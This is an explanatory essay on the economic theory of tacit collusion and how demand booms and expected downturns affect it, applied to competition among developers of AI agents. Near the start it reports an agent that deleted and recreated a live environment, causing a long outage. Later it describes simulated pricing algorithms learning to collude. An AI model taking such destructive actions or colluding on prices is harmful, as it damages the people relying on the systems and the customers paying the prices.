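# Demand Growth, Booms and Busts in Collusion Theory, Applied to Markets for AI Agents

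## Why would rivals keep a promise that nobody enforces?

In tacit collusion, competing firms limit how hard they compete without an enforceable agreement. Each firm holds back because it expects the others to retaliate if it does not. Economists developed the theory to explain how a few sellers can keep prices high for years without a contract, and sometimes without communicating. Competition authorities use it to judge whether a merger would leave too few rivals in a market. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) surveyed the theory for the European Commission with that use in mind.

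The theory also bears on how much independence companies give AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as sending emails, moving files or changing live systems. Several companies sell agents, and each could sell more independent ones than it does now. The first to do so would take customers from the rest. Yet all of them might prefer that nobody did, because a more independent agent can make more damaging mistakes, and one company's accident may bring suspicion or regulation on the others. Restraint on autonomy means a developer's choice to sell agents that act with less independence than it could profitably offer.

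The pull towards more autonomy already exists. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Nvidia, Perplexity and others rushed out autonomous agents after the success of OpenClaw, an open-source framework that let agents run with minimal guardrails. It also gives examples of the harm this can do. At Amazon Web Services, a person gave an agent the wrong permissions, and the agent deleted and recreated a live environment, causing a 13-hour outage.

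People in the AI industry already describe a related problem, the speed of AI development, in terms of game theory. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the dilemma is that everyone may be safer if all slow down, but a company that slows alone risks defeat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving outside evaluators employee-like access whatever its rivals do. He left limits on the rate of progress to coordination among companies, and called some forms of that coordination legally challenging.

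Cartel theory is useful here because cartels face the same problem. Their members gain jointly from holding back, but each gains more by cheating, and no court will enforce their agreement, since antitrust law usually bans explicit price-fixing. Game theorists have begun to apply the theory's tools to similar problems. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does so for two firms choosing how fast to advance. The fit is imperfect because the theory was developed for prices, which rivals can often see and change quickly, whereas developers build autonomy into a product. Ivaldi and colleagues thought collusion on research and development "very unlikely".

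### The repeated game

Game theorists call a single round of competition the stage game. In this one, *n* identical firms make the same product at the same constant cost per unit, and each names a price. All the buyers go to the cheapest seller, or split evenly if several firms tie.

If the firms compete only once, the price falls to cost, because at any higher price each firm could capture the whole market by charging slightly less than its rivals. The firms face a prisoner's dilemma, because all would earn more if everyone charged the monopoly price (the price a single seller would choose), but each could earn even more by undercutting rivals who charged it.

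Now suppose the same firms meet every period, with no known last period, and each sees what the others charged before. A firm can then make its price depend on the past. In the simplest plan of this kind, each firm charges the monopoly price as long as everyone always has, and prices at cost forever once anyone charges something else. A deviation is one firm breaking the shared restraint while the others keep it. Punishment is what the other firms do afterwards, which under this plan is a permanent return to full competition. The idea goes back to *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971).

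Whether the plan deters cheating depends on how much firms care about later profit. The discount factor, written δ, is the value today of one unit of profit received next period, and it lies between 0 and 1. If a firm can borrow and lend at interest rate *R* per period and faces no risk, δ equals 1/(1+*R*), so an interest rate of 10% gives a δ of about 0.91. In a 2022 lecture at MIT, the economist Glenn Ellison described δ more practically, as the discounting between the moment a firm cheats and the moment the punishment starts. Slow detection and infrequent sales therefore lower δ even when interest rates don't change. Ellison's example of infrequent sales is two defence companies competing for an order of fighter jets that comes once every 15 years.

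The threat must also be credible: the firms must want to carry it out once someone has deviated. A return to competition is credible because, when everyone else is charging cost, a firm that raises its price sells nothing and a firm that cuts its price sells at a loss. Neither move changes what the others will do next, so no firm can gain by departing from the price war. Game theorists call a set of strategies subgame perfect if no firm could gain by departing from its own strategy after any possible history, including histories that would never occur if every firm followed its strategy.

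Harsher punishments are harder to justify because they also hurt the punishers. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with one targeted rival. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that such threats can still be credible when the players punish for a limited time and anyone who fails to do their part becomes the next target or forgoes a later reward.

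Nearly all of this, including the simple price war, is open to an objection. After a deviation, the innocent firms lose money by punishing, and every firm would do better to forgive and return to the high price. If the firms can talk, they may agree to do so, and a firm that expects forgiveness has little to fear from deviating. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, found that in many games the prospect of such a fresh start strictly limits how much cooperation the players can sustain.

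Cooperation also depends on there being no known last period. If everyone knew that period 20 was the last, everyone would cheat in it because there would be no future cooperation to lose. Knowing this, they would also cheat in period 19, since cooperating then could not prevent the cheating in period 20, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed end, mutual defection throughout is the only equilibrium. People do not quite behave this way. Fudenberg and Maskin note that anecdotes and experiments both suggest a good deal of cooperation when the number of rounds is large but finite, and that a little doubt about whether one's opponent is strictly rational is enough to explain it. An uncertain end weakens cooperation much less. If the market may vanish each period with some small fixed chance, firms discount the future a bit more heavily, but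 the argument for cooperation otherwise still holds.

### The incentive constraint

Write π for the profit that the whole industry earns per period at the monopoly price, and suppose for now that demand never changes. A firm that keeps to the restraint earns its share, π/*n*, in every period. In today's money that comes to

$$\frac{\pi}{n}\left(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots\right)=\frac{\pi}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\delta}.$$

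A firm that deviates does best by pricing just under the monopoly price. It takes the whole market once and earns almost exactly π, then nothing ever again, because competition at cost leaves no profit. Its gain today is π minus the share it would have had anyway, or (*n*−1)/*n* of π. Its loss is π/*n* in every period from the next one on. The incentive constraint is the condition that the gain is no larger than the discounted loss:

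$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,\pi\;\le\;\frac{\pi}{n}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

The π cancels, and what remains simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Suppose five firms share a monopoly profit of 100 per period, so each gets 20. A firm that deviates gets 100 once, a gain of 80, but loses 20 in every later period. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, that lost profit is worth 180 today, so no firm deviates. If δ is 0.75, it is worth only 60, so every firm wants to deviate. The gain and the loss are equal when δ is 0.8.

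| Number of firms | Gain from deviating (share of π) | Loss in each later period (share of π) | Lowest δ that sustains restraint | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 5 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0.8 | 25% |
| 10 | 9/10 | 1/10 | 0.9 | 11% |

Collusion is harder to sustain with more firms because each has a smaller share of the profit to protect and more to take from the others. Unequal shares make it harder for the same reason. If two firms hold 30% and 70% of the market, the smaller one would gain 70% of π by deviating and lose 30% of π in each later period, so it needs a δ of at least 0.7, compared with 0.5 under an equal split. Collusion is even harder for the fighter-jet makers, because at a yearly discount factor of 0.95, a 15-year wait reduces δ to about 0.46, which is too low even for two equal firms.

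The constraint has another form, which is more useful once demand starts to move. Multiply both sides by *n* and divide by π, and it reads δ/(1−δ) ≥ *n*−1. The left-hand side is the value today of all future industry profit, measured in units of this period's profit. Call this the future-to-present ratio: the discounted sum of future industry profits under restraint, divided by this period's. If Π₀ is industry profit now and Π₁, Π₂ and so on are the profits to come, restraint holds today when

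$$\frac{\delta\,\Pi_1+\delta^2\,\Pi_2+\delta^3\,\Pi_3+\dots}{\Pi_0}\;\ge\;n-1.$$

With *n* firms, the future-to-present ratio must be at least *n*−1. Two firms need a future worth at least as much as the present, five need one worth at least four times as much, and ten need one worth at least nine times as much. When demand varies, this condition must hold in every period in which the firms hope to keep the full monopoly price.

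The figure *n*−1 comes from two rather extreme assumptions, that a deviator captures every customer and that punishment eliminates all profit. If some customers would stay with their old supplier, the gain from deviating is smaller and a lower ratio is enough. If firms still earn something during the punishment, the threat is weaker and the ratio must be higher.

### How much the constraint can explain

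Taken literally, the model makes collusion look far too easy. Ellison points out that 0.99 is a reasonable monthly discount factor. By the formula, a hundred firms could then hold the full monopoly price even if each took a month to notice a rival's price cut, and hardly anyone believes that happens.

He thinks the most important reason is that firms often cannot tell whether a rival has cheated. Edward Green and Robert Porter built the classic model of this in 1984. In a simplified version that Ellison teaches, two firms supply a customer who in some months orders nothing, and each firm sees only its own sales. A firm that gets no order cannot tell whether the customer bought nothing or the rival offered a secret discount. If the firms ignored every such month, cheating would go unpunished, so they respond to each one with a price war of a few months and then return to the high price. They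 fight these wars even though, in equilibrium, nobody has cheated. The firms can still keep the high price some of the time, provided that the customer orders nothing in fewer than half of all months and the firms are patient enough.

A further limit has to do with what the constraint is a condition *for*. When it holds, restraint is one possible outcome among many. Charging cost in every period remains an equilibrium however patient the firms are, because a firm that expects cut-throat competition can do no better than join in. Any price between cost and the monopoly price works too, since π cancelled out of the inequality and a smaller π cancels just as well. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem pushes this a long way. With two players, or with more under a technical condition, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the worst the others could force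 on them. (Game theorists call results of this type folk theorems, because the basic idea circulated before anyone published it.)

Ivaldi and colleagues say that the theory does not predict which of these outcomes a real industry will reach. The firms must somehow come to expect the same thing of one another, and they can fail to do so even where enforcement would be simple. When products differ, a firm may not know what its rivals would treat as a breach. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether "not upsetting your competitors" means only avoiding price cuts or also avoiding quality improvements, and whether a Christmas promotion counts.

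So the incentive constraint limits how much restraint self-interest can support. Firms cannot hold the monopoly price unless the constraint is satisfied, and even then they may not manage it. When economists call collusion "easier" in one market than in another, they usually mean only that less patient firms could sustain it there, not that it is more common.

### When demand changes

The arithmetic so far kept demand constant, which makes the size of the market irrelevant, because a market ten times as large offers ten times the gain from cheating and ten times the loss from punishment. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2002), in *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, call the unchanging environment an important limitation of the standard model. That limitation is serious for a market growing as the market for AI agents is.

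When demand changes over time, the two sides of the constraint no longer move together, because the gain from deviating rises with today's demand while the loss that follows rises with future demand. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner concluded in 1986 that restraint is hardest to maintain when demand is high, while John Haltiwanger and Joseph Harrington concluded in 1991 that it is hardest when demand is about to fall. In a fast-growing market, both the gain and the loss increase each year. Growth can therefore strengthen or weaken restraint, depending on how the future-to-present ratio changes as demand rises and what the firms expect to happen afterward.

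## Why would a boom in demand weaken an agreement?

Economists who studied cartels used to assume that price wars break out in slumps, when firms have idle plants and few orders. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, called this view folklore and argued that collusion is harder to sustain in booms. (A supergame is a game that the same players repeat.) Most economists know the argument from the journal version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986). Rotemberg and Saloner accepted that recessions could cause price wars in a theoretical model, but they rejected the folklore because the evidence they found on cement, cars and railways suggested the opposite.

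The argument is that a firm that undercuts its rivals in a boom captures an unusually large market, while the profits it gives up come from later periods, when demand will be ordinary on average.

### The model

The model keeps the simple pricing game, with *n* identical firms and a constant cost per unit, but demand now varies randomly from period to period. The shocks are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), so the chance of a boom is the same every period, regardless of past demand.

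In each period, the firms see how strong demand is, then set their prices simultaneously, and then see what the others charged. The punishment for cheating is still a permanent return to pricing at cost. If the firms had to set prices before seeing demand, cheating would be equally attractive in every period, so booms would pose no special problem.

Rotemberg and Saloner use permanent punishment, the harshest credible threat in this game, because they want to find the most profitable arrangement the firms could sustain. They concede that an endless price war is not very convincing if the firms in the industry change over time, so they use low discount factors in their numerical examples.

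### The cutoff

Write π for the industry's monopoly profit at today's level of demand, and *E* for the industry profit that the firms expect in an average future period if nobody cheats. As before, a firm that deviates gains (*n*−1)/*n* of π today. It loses its share of *E* in every later period, which is worth δ/(1−δ) × *E*/*n* in today's money. The firms can hold the monopoly price only if the gain is no larger than the loss, which simplifies to

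$$\pi\;\le\;\pi^*=\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{E}{n-1}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on today's demand. Because the shocks are i.i.d., the firms expect the same future in a boom as in a slump, so punishment would cost them the same in both. The gain from cheating, however, rises with π. The firms therefore cannot sustain the monopoly price when demand is above a cutoff, the level at which monopoly profit equals π\*.

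When demand is above the cutoff, the firms can still agree on a lower price. Their best choice is the highest price at which no firm wants to cheat, which brings industry profit down to exactly π\*. The industry therefore earns the monopoly profit or π\*, whichever is smaller. As demand rises past the cutoff, industry profit stays at π\* while sales grow, so the price has to keep falling.

The cutoff and *E* depend on each other. If the firms must hold back their profits in booms, their future profits are lower, so the punishment is weaker and the cutoff falls further. An equilibrium is a cutoff that is consistent with the future profits it produces.

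Rotemberg and Saloner need two conditions for such a cutoff to exist within the range of demand. First, there must not be too many firms for their level of patience, or they could not sustain collusion even in the weakest period. Second, demand must vary enough that the monopoly profit in the strongest boom is more than δ/[(1−δ)(*n*−1)] times the average monopoly profit. If the strongest boom is closer to the average than that, the firms can hold the monopoly price in every period.

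When firms are patient, only a very large boom would weaken their agreement. Five firms with a monthly discount factor of 0.99 could hold the monopoly price through any boom that brought less than about 25 times the average profit. Booms of ordinary size therefore matter only to firms that can barely sustain their agreement, perhaps because they are slow to detect cheating or doubt that the punishment would last.

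### Three firms, two levels of demand

In our own illustration, three firms have a discount factor of 0.7, and the industry's monopoly profit is 1 in a slump and 3 in a boom. Slumps and booms are equally likely. *Dynamic Competition* (Ellison, 2022), the slides for an MIT lecture, uses the same two-state set-up with any number of firms.

If the firms try to hold the monopoly price in both states, they expect an average industry profit of 2 per period. With δ at 0.7, δ/(1−δ) is 2.33, so future profits are worth 4.67 today. For three firms to keep to the agreement, the ratio of this value to current industry profit must be at least 2. In a slump, current profit is 1, so the ratio is 4.67 and the agreement holds easily. In a boom, current profit is 3, so the ratio is only 1.56 and the agreement fails. A firm that cheats in a boom gains 2 by taking the whole profit of 3 instead of its share of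 1, and loses only its share of future profits, which is worth 1.56.

The firms therefore need a lower boom price. A future worth 4.67 would support a boom profit of 2.33. But if booms bring only 2.33, an average period brings 1.67 instead of 2, and the future is worth only 3.89, which supports a boom profit of 1.94. Repeating the calculation gives 1.72, then 1.59, and the figures settle at 1.4. The direct way to find this is to write *x* for the boom profit and make the constraint hold exactly:

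$$2x=\frac{0.7}{0.3}\cdot\frac{1+x}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=1.4.$$

If profit is 1 in a slump and 1.4 in a boom, it averages 1.2 per period, and future profit is worth 2.8. That is exactly twice the boom profit, which is the ratio three firms need to sustain their agreement. Future profit is now 2.8 times the slump profit, so the firms can still charge the full monopoly price in slumps.

Suppose a boom brings three times as many buyers as a slump, and no buyer will pay more than 1 above cost. In a slump the firms charge the full margin of 1. In a boom they earn 1.4 from three times the sales, so the margin is only 0.47. The industry earns 40% more than in a slump while charging less than half the margin. Economists call this countercyclical pricing, because margins fall when demand is high and rise when it is low. If the boom brought thirty times as many buyers, the firms could still earn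 only 1.4 from it, and the margin would be about 0.05.

In this example, booms weaken the agreement only when the discount factor δ, which measures the firms' patience, is at least two-thirds but below 0.75. At 0.75 or more, the three firms can hold the monopoly price in booms as well as in slumps. At two-thirds, boom profit is down to 1, the same as in a slump. Below two-thirds, the firms cannot sustain any restraint, and the same threshold applies to three firms when demand never changes.

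The δ that firms need has a limit, however large the boom. *Dynamic oligopoly theory*, a set of lecture notes by Nilssen, works through the case of two firms and two equally likely demand states. The firms need a δ of 0.5 when demand is steady. When demand fluctuates, the δ they need to sustain the monopoly price in both states rises with the size of the boom but never exceeds two-thirds, because bigger booms also raise the future profits a firm would lose by cheating. For three firms, the limit is 0.8.

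### Why the lower price is not a price war

In the main model, the cartel does not collapse when demand is high. The firms foresee the temptation to cheat and lower the agreed price just enough to remove it, so nobody cheats and nobody has to carry out the punishment. The phrase "price wars during booms" can therefore mislead. After deriving the lower boom price, Nilssen asks his students, "But is this a price war?" Athey and colleagues point out that the model does not predict actual price wars in equilibrium, only that collusion succeeds to a greater or lesser degree as demand changes.

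Real price wars occur in Green and Porter's model, where firms cannot see one another's prices and weak sales make them suspect cheating. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms cut prices because sales are strong, usually keep some margin, and return to the monopoly price as soon as demand falls back. Ellison expects that if firms in a boom also had trouble observing one another, they would have to lower prices, accept more frequent breakdowns, or both.

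The lower price works only if every firm recognises it as part of the arrangement. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, simulated the model with two pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error. At a medium discount factor, when both algorithms could observe demand, they mostly learned to charge less in booms than in slumps. They cut prices much further than the theory requires, so far that booms brought almost no profit. When only one algorithm could observe demand, the arrangement failed. The other responded to the boom price as if it were cheating, the resulting price wars spread to slumps, and prices ended up low in both states. At a high discount factor, the algorithms mostly charged the same price whatever the demand, and still earned more than under competition.

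Rivals with different costs face a similar problem, since a firm whose costs happen to be low has an extra reason to undercut. Athey and colleagues added private cost shocks to the model and found that the prediction still holds. If firms are too impatient to keep a single fixed price, the best symmetric arrangement may let a firm charge less when its costs are low and demand is high, without retaliation from the other firms.

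### When restraint is all-or-nothing

Firms can lower a price by any amount, but they cannot relax some restraints gradually. For example, a developer either sells an agent that can spend a customer's money without asking, or it does not. Suppose our three firms also have only two options, to hold the full monopoly price or to compete at cost.

These firms cannot hold the monopoly price in a boom, for the same reason as before, so everyone expects competition in booms and nobody profits from them. Because only slumps are profitable, the firms now earn an average of 0.5 per period, and the future is worth 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.17. The ratio in a slump is therefore 1.17, short of the 2 required, so restraint fails in slumps too, even though it is harder to sustain in booms. These firms end up earning nothing, compared with an average of 1.2 per period for the firms that could lower their price.

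| Discount factor δ | Slump and boom profit when firms can lower the price | Slump and boom profit when restraint is all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.67 (two-thirds) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.70 | 1 and 1.4 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.72 | 1 and 1.8 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

Rotemberg and Saloner discuss firms that can only charge the monopoly price or compete. They find this restriction appealing because the strategies it leaves are "much simpler and less delicate" than adjusting the price to every level of demand. The firms know that the monopoly price cannot be sustained in a boom, so they expect competition, and this expectation is enough to make them compete. Since they earn less overall than firms that adjust their price, they have less to lose from punishment and can cooperate at fewer levels of demand. Rotemberg and Saloner still expect a cutoff,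 with the monopoly price below it and competition above.

In our example no cutoff remains because booms are as common as slumps. Three firms that earn nothing in booms need a δ of at least 0.8 to keep restraint in slumps. But at 0.8 they are patient enough to hold the monopoly price in a boom of any size, so all-or-nothing restraint either holds in both states or fails in both.

The pattern that Rotemberg and Saloner describe appears when booms are rarer. If a boom comes in one period out of four and δ rises to 0.75, δ/(1−δ) equals 3. Restraint in both states would bring 1.5 in an average period, so the future would be worth 4.5 and the boom ratio would be 1.5, which is too low. Restraint in slumps alone would bring 0.75 in an average period, so the future would be worth 2.25, which is enough to sustain restraint in slumps. The firms would then show restraint most of the time and compete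 fully in the occasional boom, and no one would regard that competition as a breach. Rotemberg and Saloner rely on this version when they cite an outbreak of open competition in the American car industry in 1955 as support for their theory.

### Where the result weakens

In the model so far, a firm that cuts its price slightly takes the whole market. Rotemberg and Saloner also look at firms that choose how much to produce and let the market set the price, which is called Cournot competition. A firm then cheats by producing more than its agreed share while the others keep their output unchanged. It sells more, but the extra output lowers the price of everything it sells. The punishment is also milder than under price competition, because firms that compete on output still make some profit.

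Higher demand need not increase the temptation to cheat in this setting. Suppose that a boom adds the same number of sales at every price and that the firms keep their price constant. Each firm sells 10 units in a slump and 20 in a boom, at a margin of 7 per unit. A firm that cheats can sell 5 more units by cutting its price by 1, which reduces its margin to 6. The extra units earn it 30 in either state, but the lower price costs it 10 on its existing sales in a slump and 20 in a boom. Cheating therefore raises its profit by 20 in a slump but only 10 in a boom.

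Rotemberg and Saloner present this as a counterexample to their own main result. They assume that demand has constant elasticity, meaning that a 1% price change always changes sales by the same percentage, so that the monopoly price is the same in both states. That assumption fits badly with the rest of the argument, because if demand has the same constant elasticity in both states, a boom multiplies sales at every price instead of adding a fixed number, and a cheat's extra sales grow too. The counterexample is more convincing in their other version, in which the firms simply hold their price constant. When demand and costs are both linear, they find that the temptation always rises with demand, though the effect on prices is weaker than in the main model. The agreed price still rises in booms, but beyond a certain point it falls increasingly short of the monopoly price.

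Rising marginal cost also limits the result. If each extra unit costs more to make than the last, a firm that undercuts its rivals may not want to serve every buyer. Rotemberg and Saloner give an example with five firms and a discount factor δ of 0.7. With constant costs, the five firms could not collude at all, since they would need a δ of at least 0.8. With rising costs they can sustain some restraint. As demand increases, the agreed price rises up to the cutoff and then falls, as in the main model, but at very high demand it rises again. By then a cheating firm would expand only until its marginal cost reached the price, and would turn the remaining buyers away. Further growth in demand therefore adds nothing to what it could gain by cheating at that price, but does add to what it earns by cooperating, so the temptation to cheat shrinks and the firms can sustain a higher price. A fixed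 limit on capacity is a more extreme case. *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels* (Knittel and Lepore, 2006) finds that firms facing such a limit may fight a different kind of price war, in which they set prices at random.

For a growing market, the most important assumption is that demand shocks are i.i.d. A boom threatens collusion in this model because firms expect demand to be lower, on average, afterwards. Rotemberg and Saloner say that if firms knew future demand would also be high, the threat of losing those profits might be enough to make them collude now. They also warn that a government that kept demand steady might help oligopolies collude all the time, leaving the economy in "a permanent recession". Haltiwanger and Harrington, in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, dropped the i.i.d. assumption and let firms'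 expectations change with demand.

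## Why would an expected fall in demand weaken it?

In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms' expectations about future demand never change, because they can't use today's demand to predict tomorrow's. Real firms can often see that an economy is recovering or that a product is going out of fashion, and they expect the trend to continue for a while. Haltiwanger and Harrington added this foresight to the theory by having demand follow a cycle that every firm can predict. They found that a firm gains most from cheating in a boom, but that collusion is hardest to sustain in a recession, because a firm that starts a price war when demand is falling gives up relatively little future profit.

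### A cycle that everyone can foresee

The pricing game and the punishment are the same as in Rotemberg and Saloner's model; only the path of demand differs. Demand rises to a single peak, falls to a trough, and repeats this cycle forever. The upturn and the downturn can differ in length and speed. The firms know the whole path, so they always know whether demand is about to rise or fall.

*Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* (Fabra, 2003) restates the model, then adds limits on how much each firm can produce. If those limits are tight enough, they can reverse the result. Fabra calls a period a boom if demand is higher in the next period and a recession if it is lower, so the peak, after which demand falls, is part of the recession.

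### Two dates with the same demand

Demand can be the same at two dates, one when it is rising and one when it is falling. A firm that undercuts its rivals gains the same amount on either date because it captures the same market. Any difference in its incentive to undercut must therefore come from what it loses afterwards.

In our own illustration, the industry's monopoly profit runs 1, 2, 3, 2 and then repeats, and the discount factor δ is 0.7. Profit is 2 twice in each cycle. The value of all future profits, seen from each of those dates, is

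$$\text{rising: }\;0.7(3)+0.49(2)+0.343(1)+0.240(2)+\dots=5.14$$

$$\text{falling: }\;0.7(1)+0.49(2)+0.343(3)+0.240(2)+\dots=4.20$$

The firms expect a total profit of 8 over a full cycle from either date, but the timing differs. When demand is rising, the peak comes next and the trough follows two periods later, whereas when demand is falling, the trough comes first. The ratio of discounted future profit to the current profit of 2 is therefore 2.57 when demand is rising and 2.10 when it is falling.

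Suppose there are three firms, which need a ratio of at least 2. A firm that cheats at either date gains 1.33. It loses future profits worth 1.71 if demand is rising but only 1.40 if demand is falling. The loss exceeds the gain at both dates, so the agreement holds, but only narrowly when demand is falling.

The argument works for any cycle with a single peak. The proof, which Fabra adapts from Haltiwanger and Harrington, pairs each date in the upturn with the last date in the downturn on which demand is at least as high, so a firm gains at least as much by cheating on the later date. The two dates divide the cycle into a good stretch, which runs from the earlier date over the peak to the later one, and a bad stretch, which runs through the trough and back up. A firm that cheats on the earlier date loses the profits of the good stretch first and then those of the bad stretch. If it cheats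 on the later date instead, it loses the profits of the bad stretch first, and its total loss is smaller because it discounts the good stretch more heavily.

For every date in the upturn, there is a date in the downturn when restraint is harder, so the hardest date cannot be in the upturn. As firms become gradually less patient, they first fail to hold the monopoly price either at the peak or at a later date before the trough, although the gain from cheating is always greatest at the peak.

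### Where the weakest point falls

In the cycle 1, 2, 3, 2 the ratio is lowest at the peak, where it is 1.45. If demand falls more gently at first, so that profit runs 1, 2, 3, 2.9, the ratio is lowest one period after the peak. *Country Cartels* (Bernhardt and Rastad, 2014) summarises Haltiwanger and Harrington as finding that collusion is hardest at the peak, which is true of the first cycle but not of every cycle.

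| Date in the cycle | Steep fall: profit now | Value of future profits | Ratio | Gentle fall: profit now | Value of future profits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trough | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1 | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| Rising | 2 | 5.14 | 2.57 | 2 | 5.72 | 2.86 |
| Peak | 3 | 4.34 | 1.45 | 3 | 5.17 | 1.72 |
| Falling | 2 | 4.20 | 2.10 | 2.9 | 4.48 | 1.55 |

When demand starts to fall, there is less to gain by cheating today, which helps the agreement, but the bad periods are closer, which hurts it. In the steep cycle, current profit drops by a third between the peak and the next period, while the value of future profits drops by only 3%. The temptation to cheat shrinks much faster than the future profits a cheater would lose, so the agreement is hardest to sustain at the peak. In the gentle cycle, current profit drops by 3% and the value of future profits by 13%, because the market is still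 nearly as large as at the peak but the slump is now one period away instead of two. The agreement is therefore harder to sustain just after the peak than at the peak itself.

In this cycle, with δ at 0.7, collusion is weakest at the peak if profit falls below about 2.67 in the next period, a drop of more than 11%. If profit falls by less, collusion is weakest after the peak. More patient firms care less about the order in which good and bad periods arrive, so with δ at 0.9 a drop of just over 3% is enough to make the peak the weakest point. But when demand turns smoothly and firms can change their prices often, profit falls very little in the first period after the peak, and collusion is weakest some time later.

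The difference matters to firms that can only just sustain their agreement. In the gentle cycle, three firms with a δ of 0.74 could hold the monopoly price at the peak but not in the period after it. Demand would have fallen by only 3%, so an observer looking only at current sales would have trouble explaining why prices had weakened.

### What happens to prices

As in Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms that cannot hold the monopoly price can agree on a lower one. Haltiwanger and Harrington conclude that, at the same level of demand, the price is lower when demand is falling than when it is rising. Economists can look for this difference in real markets to separate the effect of expected demand from that of current demand.

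In our steep cycle, with three firms and a δ of 0.7, the ratio at the peak is 1.45. The firms need a ratio of 2, so they have to lower the peak price. The lower peak profit reduces the value of future profit at every other date. On the way down, the ratio was only slightly above 2 and now falls below it, so the firms have to lower the price there too. On the way up, they can still charge the full monopoly price. After these adjustments, industry profit is 1 at the trough, 2 on the way up, 1.92 at the peak and 1.83 on the way down.

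Suppose demand is the number of buyers, and no buyer will pay more than 1 above cost. The margins are then 1 at the trough, 1 on the way up, 0.64 at the peak and 0.91 on the way down. The margin is 9% lower when demand is falling than when it is rising, even with the same number of buyers.

The lowest margin is still at the peak. As in the earlier theory, Haltiwanger and Harrington found that firms price countercyclically for a range of discount factors. In their numerical simulations, this tendency was stronger in recessions than in booms, as it is in our example. While demand rises, the margin stays at 1 until it drops at the peak. While demand falls, the margin rises at every step, because each fall leaves less to gain by cheating and the recovery is getting nearer. This difference between recessions and booms comes from simulations, so it may not hold for every cycle, but the result about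 the weakest point holds for any cycle with a single peak.

The agreement is in danger when firms expect to lose demand that they still have. In both of our cycles it is safest at the trough, where the ratio is 5 or more, because a firm would gain little by undercutting its rivals and a recovery is coming. These results don't support the old belief that price wars break out because business is bad. If price wars do break out when demand is already low, something else must be causing them.

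### When firms cannot see one another's conduct

The best-known alternative is hidden conduct, which appeared earlier in Ellison's classroom version. In the original model, from Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which depends on total output and on a random demand shock that nobody observes.

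The firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all return for a fixed number of periods to the output they would choose under ordinary competition, whatever happens to the price, and then restrict output again.

Write *c* for what a firm expects to earn per period while the agreement is working, *d* for what it earns during a price war, and *F* for the chance that the price falls below the trigger in a given period. If a war begins in the period after the low price and cooperation resumes *T* periods after it, a firm that starts in a cooperative period can expect profits worth

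$$V=\frac{d}{1-\delta}+\frac{c-d}{1-\delta+(\delta-\delta^{T})F}.$$

The first term is what the firm would earn if it always competed. The second is the extra value of collusion, which shrinks as price wars become more likely or last longer. A firm that secretly produces more than its share raises *c*, but it also pushes the market price down and so raises *F*. The agreement holds if these two effects balance at the agreed output. The firms may therefore need to produce somewhat more than a monopolist would, even in good times, because this reduces the temptation to cheat and lets them fight fewer or shorter price wars.

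Green and Porter give an example in which firms see the price once a week, each week of cooperation has a 2.5% chance of triggering a price war, and each war lasts ten weeks. Cooperation then lasts 40 weeks on average, so the industry has about one price war a year. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for American railways in the 1880s.

As in Ellison's version, the firms fight a price war although nobody has cheated. Each firm can work out that the others had no reason to cheat, so none of them mistakes weak demand for cheating.

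Green and Porter's mechanism has little in common with an expected fall in demand. Their shocks are independent from period to period, so the value of future cooperation is the same after a weak month as after a strong one. An unforeseen fall that firms cannot observe directly leads to a real price war, whereas Haltiwanger and Harrington's firms only lower the agreed price.

Better information also has opposite effects in the two models. If Green and Porter's firms could measure demand accurately, they could distinguish a slump from cheating and would not need to start price wars during slumps. Haltiwanger and Harrington's firms struggle to sustain collusion because they know exactly how demand will change. If they did not foresee the downturn, firms at the peak would expect more profit from continued collusion and would find it easier to refrain from undercutting each other.

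### When an extra dollar matters more in a slump

Bernhardt and Rastad offer another explanation, in which every firm can see demand and nobody expects it to fall. They had in mind cartels of countries, such as the oil exporters' organisation OPEC, whose members care how export profits affect their citizens. They cite the economist Frederic Scherer's observation that price-cutting is most common among oligopolists with high fixed costs when business declines. They also note that two of OPEC's largest production wars, in 1986 and 1997, came when demand was extremely low.

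Their model has two sellers who choose output after seeing demand, and demand shocks are i.i.d., as in Rotemberg and Saloner's model. They add a fixed operating cost, which each seller pays every period however much it sells. They also make the sellers risk-averse, so an extra dollar is worth more to a seller when its profit is low. A seller values a profit of *y* at *y* raised to the power α, where α is between 0 and 1 and a lower α means greater risk aversion.

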